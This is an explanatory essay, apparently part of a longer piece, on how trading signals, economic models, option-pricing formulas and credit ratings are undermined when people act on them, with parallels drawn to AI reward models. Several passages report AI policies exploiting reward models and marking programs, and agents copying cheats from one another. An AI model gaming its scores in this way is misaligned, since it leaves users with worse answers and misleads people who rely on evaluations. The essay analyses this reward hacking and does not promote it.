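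Signals also tend to earn more when trading on them is riskier or more expensive. One such risk is idiosyncratic risk, meaning swings in a share's price that have nothing to do with its industry. A trader who correctly spots a mispriced share can still lose money if the price swings the wrong way first. McLean and Pontiff ranked all shares on this risk from 0 to 1. Portfolios whose shares ranked 0.1 higher on average earned about 0.2 percentage points a month more, both before and after publication. Portfolios of larger companies, whose shares are cheaper to trade, earned less in both periods.

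This fits the idea that traders leave a mispricing alone when correcting it costs too much. But the theory also implies that predictors that are expensive to trade on should lose less of their return after publication, and the evidence for this is weak. Of the six measures of cost, only the dollar volume of trading made a statistically significant difference to the size of the drop.

After publication, a predictor's returns also began to move with those of other published predictors. Before publication, a predictor's return rose by 0.75 points on average when the average return on other unpublished predictors rose by one point, and it had no relation to the returns of published ones. After publication, it rose by only 0.07 points with a one-point rise in the average return on unpublished predictors, and by 0.64 points with the same rise for other published ones. A natural explanation is that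 the same funds were trading on all the published predictors, buying when they had money to invest and selling when they needed cash.

The link was weaker than one might infer from the figure of 0.64. Averaging many portfolios cancels most of their separate movements, so even a faint common movement stands out. If 51 equally volatile portfolios all have a correlation of 0.033 with one another, the average among the 97 predictors, each will still move by about 0.63 points when the average of the other 50 moves by one point. Spreading money over many published predictors therefore still gave an investor a good deal of protection in ordinary months.

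### How much of the original return was luck?

Journals prefer striking results, so the predictors they publish will include some that performed well by luck. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, point out that the 26% drop is a poor measure of this luck because it rests on only a few years of data for each predictor. They put its standard error at about 10 percentage points, so luck could account for anything from none of the original return to nearly half.

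They get a sharper estimate from the t-statistic, which is a predictor's average return divided by its standard error. A useless predictor has a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 about one time in 20, so a researcher who tries 20 useless ideas can expect to find one that looks good. But the researcher would have to try about 16,000 useless ideas to expect a t-statistic beyond 4, and 74 of the 207 predictors in their collection exceed that level.

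Their simplest model treats each t-statistic as a true value plus noise with variance 1, and discounts it in the same way as the noisy reward-model scores described earlier. The published t-statistics imply that the true values of researchers' ideas have a variance of about 9, so noise makes up one tenth of the total variance. The correction is therefore one tenth, and a predictor that earned 1.00% in its sample had a true return of about 0.90%. More elaborate methods give corrections of 10% to 15%. *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2020) uses one of these methods and estimates 12.3%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

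If luck accounts for about 12 points of the 58-point drop, then the other 46 points reflect a real fall in the predictors' returns. That is more than the 32 points McLean and Pontiff attribute to publication. But other changes in the market could also have lowered returns, so publication may not explain all 46 points.

### Publication or cheaper trading?

Trading became much cheaper and faster during the years in which most of these studies appeared. US exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar in 2001, and computers took over much of the trading. Cheaper trading would let investors correct pricing mistakes they already knew about or had found for themselves. McLean and Pontiff tried to remove such effects by comparing each predictor with the others in the same month. The drops became 31% before publication and 53% after it, which leaves 22 percentage points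 for publication.

A stronger challenge comes from predictors that nobody had proposed. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) used a computer to form 29,000 ratios from company accounts, with no theory behind them. For each published predictor, they selected the ratios with a t-statistic above 2 over the years covered by the original study, about 6,000 ratios per predictor on average. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return, compared with 51% for the ratios.

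If publication were the main cause of the decay, the unpublished ratios should decay less. But the comparison is imperfect, because many of these ratios measure the same things as published predictors, such as investment or the issuing of new shares. Traders who act on a published predictor would also correct the prices that a similar ratio picks out.

The timing of the decline is harder to explain away. The types of ratio that had worked best from 1963 to 1980 showed no average decline in returns from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 their returns were 40% of the original level. In a regression on the published predictors, Chen and colleagues also allowed all returns to change after 2004. That change accounted for nearly the whole decline, and for most predictors the end of the original sample then made no measurable difference. But the estimate has a standard error of about 15% of the original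 return, and the regression uses the end of the sample, not the date of publication, so a moderate publication effect remains possible.

The same study casts doubt on the idea that these returns are payment for risk. Returns fell by 71% for predictors that their discoverers had attributed to risk, and by 42% for the rest. The first group had only 36 predictors and the difference is barely significant, but returns that were a lasting payment for risk should not have fallen at all.

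Evidence from other countries suggests that a signal can keep its value after investors learn about it. In *Anomalies Across the Globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2020) studied 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States, even though investors everywhere can read the journals. They suggest that barriers to trading keep some markets separate, so known pricing errors survive there. The finding also fits the view that a published signal loses its value only where enough traders can afford to trade on it.

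### What is left

By 2026, published signals had little profit left for large investors. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) calculated the returns on about 200 published predictors up to the end of 2005 and from 2006 onwards. They did this for all US shares and again for just the largest companies, which make up 90% of the market's value. The table gives the median predictor's monthly return.

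| | All shares | Largest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Even the earlier returns depended heavily on very small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade in quantity. These figures also exclude trading costs. Chen and Welch cite an estimate that, after those costs, the average published predictor has lost about 0.01% a month across all shares since 2005.

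They apply the same correction for luck as Chen and Zimmermann. Luck alone would give the t-statistics a variance of about 1. Among the largest companies since 2006 the variance was 1.09, so only 8% of the variation reflects real differences between predictors, compared with 90% in the original samples. The best predictor, a measure of profitability, earned 0.66% a month. The correction shrinks this to 0.06%, assuming that a typical predictor earns nothing, or to 0.13%, assuming that it earns the group's average.

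Chen and Welch compare two eras, so they can't separate the effect of publication from that of cheaper trading. They also test each predictor as its discoverers described it. Strategies that combine many predictors by machine learning, or that use private data, may do better.

### When too many traders hold the same position

A predictor becomes dangerous when many investors hold the same shares with borrowed money, not simply when its return shrinks. Traders call such a position crowded, and low returns alone are not enough to identify one. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) lists other possible causes of falling returns, including chance and changes in volatility, trading costs and the mix of companies. An earlier version of the paper fitted a curve to falling returns and interpreted departures from it as crowding, but the revision no longer supports that interpretation.

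Crowding can even raise returns for a while. Each new buyer pushes up the price of shares that earlier buyers already own, so the strategy looks most successful while money is still flowing in.

Jeremy Stein (2009), in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, explains why skilled traders may not notice that they have pushed a price too high. A trader who can calculate that a share is worth $110 has an anchor, and will stop buying at that price however many others are buying. A momentum trader has no anchor, because he buys shares that have risen recently without estimating what they are worth. He can't tell whether a price has risen because of good news or because other momentum traders have bought.

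Suppose good news raises a company's true value from $100 to $110, and slow investors at first move the price only to $104. Momentum traders see the rise and buy, and each adds $0.06 to the price. If 100 of them buy, the price reaches $110. If 150 buy, it reaches $113, and none of them can tell from the price that too many have bought.

Momentum traders may still make prices more accurate. If there are 50 or 150 of them with equal probability, the price ends $3 from the true value, compared with $6 if they had stayed away. But suppose that only 20 buy three times out of four, and 340 buy the fourth time. The average number is still 100, but the price now ends $4.80 too low or $14.40 too high, an average error of $7.20. Prices are then less accurate than without the traders, even though the traders are right about their average number.

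Dong Lou and Christopher Polk (2022) proposed a measure of this kind of crowding in *Comomentum*. They take the tenth of shares that rose most over the past year, which momentum traders would buy, and the tenth that fell most, which they would sell short. They calculate how closely the weekly returns within each group moved together during that year, after removing movements shared by the whole market or by broad types of company. If many traders are buying and selling the same group at the same time, its shares should move together more than their businesses would explain.

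When this correlation was low, momentum earned a profit that did not later reverse, as expected if traders were only speeding up a justified price change. When it was high, strong reversals followed the gains, which suggests that traders had pushed prices past their true values. The measure is indirect, since news affecting all the winning companies could also make their shares move together.

### August 2007

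Crowding does the most damage when investors exit the trade. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that traded US shares by computer suffered record losses, although the US stock market ended the week higher. The funds' holdings were private, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed events in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) by simulating a simple strategy that buys shares that did worse than the market the day before and sells short those that did better.

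This strategy's average daily return, before costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. A fund can make up for a shrinking return by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo assumed that by 2007 a typical fund held $4 of shares and had sold short another $4 for each dollar of its own money, which made every gain or loss four times as large.

| Date | Simulated return | With borrowing |
|---|---|---|
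| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.7% |

Khandani and Lo propose that one or more large funds had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses in unrelated markets such as mortgages. Selling the shares they owned pushed those prices down, and buying back the shares they had sold short pushed those prices up. Other funds held the same positions, so they lost money on both sides. Lenders and internal risk limits then forced some of them to sell too, causing further losses for the rest.

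The rebound on Friday supports this account, because prices would have had no reason to recover so fast if the companies themselves had been in trouble. It also shows how costly a forced exit was. A fund with this much borrowing would have been down about 25% by Thursday evening, but only about 7% a day later if it could hold on. A fund that had to sell everything on Thursday kept the whole loss.

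The explanation remains a hypothesis because it rests on simulated returns, not records of who sold what. Using data on individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2011) later found signs that funds had begun selling in July. They also found that market makers, the firms that are normally ready to buy and sell at any time, pulled back starting on 8 August. This left fewer buyers for funds that needed to sell, so each sale moved prices further.

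## How far does the comparison with markets hold?

The funds that lost money in August 2007 had based their strategies on past prices, and their own trading then changed how prices behaved. The investor George Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, calls this kind of feedback reflexivity. He starts from the propositions that people's overall view of a situation they take part in is always biased or inconsistent, and that they change the situation by acting on that view. Nobody's opinion affects whether it is raining, but saying "I love you" may change how the other person behaves, and that response may change the speaker's own feelings.

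Soros distinguishes two kinds of feedback. Negative feedback brings views and reality closer together, as when traders buy an underpriced share until its price is about right. Positive feedback drives them apart until people can no longer ignore the gap. In the 1970s, banks used ratios such as debt to national income to decide how much to lend to countries like Brazil. They treated these ratios as objective criteria, but their own loans improved the ratios, which encouraged more lending until US interest rates rose and the bubble burst in 1982.

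Soros limits reflexivity to situations with "thinking participants" and leaves open whether a computer program that trades shares would count. The answer makes little difference to overoptimisation, because a policy adapts to a reward model's scores whether or not it has beliefs about them.

### The Lucas critique

Governments in the 1970s used statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such comparisons were invalid, even if the models forecast well. The relationships in the models come from people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy therefore changes the relationships that economists used to evaluate it.

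One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Each supplier sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, suppliers partly mistake this for higher demand for their own products, and they produce more:

$$\text{output above trend} = k\,(\text{inflation}-\text{expected inflation}).$$

Suppose k is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who studies many such years will find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point of extra output. But if the government acts on this finding and holds inflation at 4%, people come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears.

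The size of k can change too. In Lucas's model it is proportional to τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level. If the two variances are equal and a new policy triples σ², k halves, because suppliers treat a higher price as weaker evidence of demand for their own product.

Reward models have a similar weakness, though this parallel is an inference. A reward model's accuracy on the starting policy's answers is poor evidence of its accuracy on the answers that optimisation will produce, just as accurate forecasts under one economic policy are poor evidence about a new one. In Lucas's example the change comes from people revising their expectations, whereas training changes the mix of answers without any such revision.

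Lucas also thought that economists might be able to forecast how people would respond to a fully explained change of rules, but not to a series of unannounced decisions. He didn't claim that announced rules produce better results. Björkegren and colleagues relied on this kind of forecast for the robust scoring rule in Kenya, which they designed around their estimates of how people would respond to a visible formula.

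### Option prices and the Black–Scholes formula

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. *An Equation and its Worlds*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2003), describes how the market changed after traders began to use the formula.

At first the formula fitted actual prices only roughly, and it fitted prices on the new Chicago options exchange worse than those in New York. By the second half of the 1970s, the remaining differences in Chicago were too small to matter economically. The fit improved partly because Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to find options on the same share that were expensive or cheap relative to each other. They sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which moved prices towards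 the formula's values.

The formula's assumptions also became more realistic. It assumes that trading is free and that traders can borrow as much as they like, and neither was close to true in 1973. Trading costs later fell, and professional option traders gained permission to buy shares entirely with borrowed money if they held roughly the number the formula recommended. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, conclude that the theory succeeded because markets changed to fit it, rather than because it had discovered existing price patterns.

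The fit became worse again after the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. The formula assumes that percentage changes in share prices follow a normal distribution. On that assumption, the fall in one set of US share-index futures that day had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. A column on Today in the Markets, apparently by MacKenzie, suggests that the formula probably made the crash worse. A strategy called portfolio insurance used the formula to protect investors by selling more index futures as prices fell. This was sensible when few investors used the strategy, but when many did, their sales pushed prices down further. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the title word for cases where using a model undermines its assumptions.

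MacKenzie argues that if the formula had been right all along and traders had just taken a few years to learn it, prices would not have moved away from it after 1987. Traders might have learned from the crash that large falls were more likely than the formula implied, but he cites evidence that the change in option prices was too big for this to explain fully. He also says he chose the case partly because it seemed likely to show a theory changing the market, so it can't show how often that happens.

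### Does reflexivity predict anything?

The usual objection to the idea that a theory can influence prices is that it predicts nothing, because the theory's influence can explain prices moving either towards the theory or away from it. Foss (2006), in *Pomo Periscope VI*, calls the label for movement away from the theory "ad hoc" and suspiciously convenient for telling stories afterwards. He was criticising MacKenzie's field, but the same objection applies to Soros.

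Soros agrees, up to a point, with critics who say he is stating the obvious. He also accepts that his theory fails the philosopher Karl Popper's test of a scientific theory, though he thinks mainstream economics fails it too. His main reply is that exact, timeless laws are impossible where people's decisions shape the outcome, so it is a mistake to demand them. He says he can identify a trend but can't say when it will change. He also offers his trading record as evidence that his approach works, but his success may be due to luck or to skills unrelated to his philosophy. He thinks much depends on whether anyone can model the feedback properly.

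### When does repeated retraining settle?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) supplied such a model in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results once people have responded to it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on an example z. A model θ* is stable if it is the best model for the data that it causes:

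$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Someone who deploys a stable model, collects new data and retrains will get the same model back. From any other starting point, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when θ changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Retraining therefore converges if people respond weakly enough, given the shape of the loss.

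For a simple case, suppose a forecast of θ shifts the outcome to a + εθ, where ε can now be positive or negative. After publishing θ, the forecaster sees that outcome and uses it as the next forecast. The forecast is stable when θ = a + εθ, which gives

$$\theta^*=\frac{a}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Each round multiplies the distance from this value by ε. The forecasts therefore converge when ε is between −1 and 1 and diverge when its absolute value is greater than 1. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the general condition gives the same limit. The table uses a = 10 and a first forecast of 0.

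| ε | Successive forecasts | Stable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | 6.67 |
| 1.5 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | −20 |
| −1.5 | 0, 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25 | 4 |

A positive ε describes a forecast that helps bring itself about, such as a prediction of high house prices that makes buyers pay more. A negative ε describes one that defeats itself, such as a warning of heavy traffic that keeps drivers at home. In either case, the strength of the response determines whether the loop settles. This partly answers the objection that reflexivity can't be used to predict anything, since someone who measures ε in the first few rounds can make testable predictions about later ones. But a real market has no single ε, and ε changes when people discover a new way to game a rule.

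A stable model is not necessarily a good one. In the earlier example, an agency pays people according to a measure they can game. If the agency starts by giving the measure full weight and keeps retraining, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at 0.68. The payments are then less accurate than if the agency had committed to a weight of 0.59. Similarly, a reward model that developers keep retraining might settle at a point where it predicts annotators' choices well, even though a different reward model would have led to better answers.

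### Trading and gaming compared

Economists and AI researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, so the comparison has to be inferred from the two sets of results.

McLean and Pontiff found that trading signals lose much of their value after publication, and something similar happens to benchmarks. But the information in a trading signal isn't lost. In the earlier example, traders who expected a $100 share to reach $101 pushed its price to $100.60, so the price then showed everyone most of what only those traders had known. Gaming a benchmark destroys information. If some models learn to satisfy a marking program without reading the tax letters, full marks no longer show that a model can explain a letter, and no other public number shows this. A shrinking trading profit can therefore mean that prices have become more accurate, but when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the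 models may have learned the task or merely gamed the marking.

Trading can make prices worse, as when the momentum traders in Stein's account push a price too high. This is the closest match in markets to overoptimisation. In both cases pressure helps up to a point and then does harm, and nobody can tell where that point is from the price or the score alone.

The comparison holds well for the danger of a shared flaw. Before August 2007 many funds held the same positions, and the members of a reward-model ensemble often make the same errors. In each case, spreading the risk over several funds or models gives less protection than one would expect from their number. But the damage spreads differently, because one fund's forced sales caused losses at the others, while one reward model's error doesn't make another's worse. Agents that copy exploits from each other are more like the funds, since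 one agent's cheating can lead others to cheat.

Traders also can't see how many others have made the same trade, just as developers can't see how many rivals have tuned their models to the same benchmark. But this ignorance harms different people in each case. A trader who joins a crowded trade may lose money, whereas a developer who games a benchmark gets the same score however many others do it, though perhaps a lower ranking. The harm falls on people who rely on the scores and can't tell how many are inflated.

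A more basic difference is that a profitable trade has limited capacity. Each purchase raises the price and leaves less profit for the next buyer. A flaw in a marking program keeps giving full marks however many answers exploit it, and every copy of a model can use it. Some training methods limit the gain. Under GRPO, for example, an exploit earns no advantage once every answer in a group uses it, but by then the policy has already learned the exploit, and the scores do not push it to stop.

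Losses also discipline traders more than they discipline models. Funds in crowded trades lost heavily in August 2007, whereas a policy that exploits a reward model gets more reward, and users get the bad answers. Developers can impose a penalty themselves. In Vaid's experiments, fewer agents copied an accepted cheat after the record showed that it had been punished in an audit. Customers may eventually abandon a company whose models do well only on tests, but this happens much more slowly than a fund loses money.

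A market price changes as people trade, while a reward model stays the same until it is retrained. Optimising against a fixed reward model is like trading with a dealer who keeps selling a share at $100 however many people buy it. Regular retraining on fresh labels makes the reward model more like a market, but it corrects errors only at intervals, and only if the annotators notice them.

### Credit ratings as a closer parallel

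A credit rating resembles a reward model more closely than a share price does, because an agency calculates it with a fixed method and people can design securities to score well. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and fund managers pooled loans and other debts into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). They sold claims on each pool in layers called tranches, with the lowest tranche taking the first losses. Agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) then rated the tranches, with AAA as the top grade. The grade was valuable in itself because it affected which investors could buy a tranche. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) cites a survey in which 74% of US fund managers could buy only securities that met a minimum rating.

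Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*, explain how risky loans could support AAA securities. One deal, Octagon V, held $300 million of mostly low-rated loans, yet its AAA tranche supplied 79% of the funding. The other tranches would absorb the first losses, up to 21% of the pool. If investors recovered half the value of each defaulted loan (an invented figure), about 42% of the loans would have to default before the AAA tranche lost anything. The expected default rate was 14.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, so 42% was almost seven standard deviations away. But the standard deviation, and so the margin of safety, depends on how strongly defaults are correlated. If the true standard deviation were 12 points, the same threshold would be only 2.3 standard deviations away.

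Marginal Revolution's *How did the credit rating agencies misfire?* (2008) quotes the argument that issuers exploited this kind of calculation. Once an agency has fixed its formulas, issuers can look for assets that the formulas overrate and package them into tranches worth more than the assets. The quoted writer finds this argument persuasive but difficult to test.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found suggestive evidence in 3,912 tranches of CDOs backed by company loans. By value, 70.7% of the tranches were rated AAA, although in 85% of the deals the underlying loans had an average rating of B, well below investment grade. The deals also looked much alike, and 63% followed one of four designs. Benmelech and Dlugosz "speculate" that issuers used a standard template to get the highest rating at the lowest cost.

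Issuers also had access to part of the scoring system. After buying or selling loans, Octagon V's issuer had to run an S&P program to confirm that the pool still passed the agency's tests. Investors had little public information about how the agencies calculated ratings so, as with Colombia's poverty score, the people who could change the inputs knew more about the method than those who relied on the result.

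None of this proves that issuers gamed the ratings of these deals. Dividing risky loans into tranches can produce a safe security, and a shared template may simply be cheap. When Benmelech and Dlugosz wrote in 2009, CDOs backed by company loans had also suffered much less than those backed by mortgage securities.

The case that ratings were gamed is stronger for mortgage-backed CDOs. According to MacKenzie, who drew on documents and 87 interviews, one group at each agency rated the mortgage securities, and another took those ratings as given and analysed the CDO much as it would a pool of company debt. This two-stage process made it highly profitable to repackage mortgage securities as CDOs, and banks did so on a huge scale. The International Monetary Fund later estimated losses of $290 billion on such CDOs, out of $1.4 trillion in the crisis as a whole.

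The repackaging also removed a safeguard. Investors in the riskier tranches of mortgage securities used to examine the loans carefully because they would be among the first to lose money. When CDOs replaced those investors as buyers, fewer people had a reason to check.

But issuers exploiting a fixed formula explain only part of the rating failures. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that the results of one agency's model were more accurate than the ratings the agency gave. Gaming of the model alone would not explain why the agency's own adjustments made the ratings worse. *The role of ratings in the subprime mortgage crisis* (2010) lists reactivity, meaning that people change their behaviour because someone is rating them, as one of five problems behind the failures.

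Competition between agencies may explain some of those adjustments. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that agencies raised ratings above their models' results when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Issuers may also have chosen whichever agency was most generous. In December 2005 S&P updated its criteria and warned that it might downgrade 35 tranches from 18 deals. NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis* points out that only S&P had rated 14 of those deals, which suggests that their issuers had shopped around. But shopping can't explain everything, because AAA tranches rated by both S&P and Moody's defaulted more often than those rated by only one.

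Reward model training has no equivalent to the rating agencies' competition for customers. But a company that sells evaluations to AI developers could face the same competitive pressure, since a developer could switch to an evaluator with easier tests.
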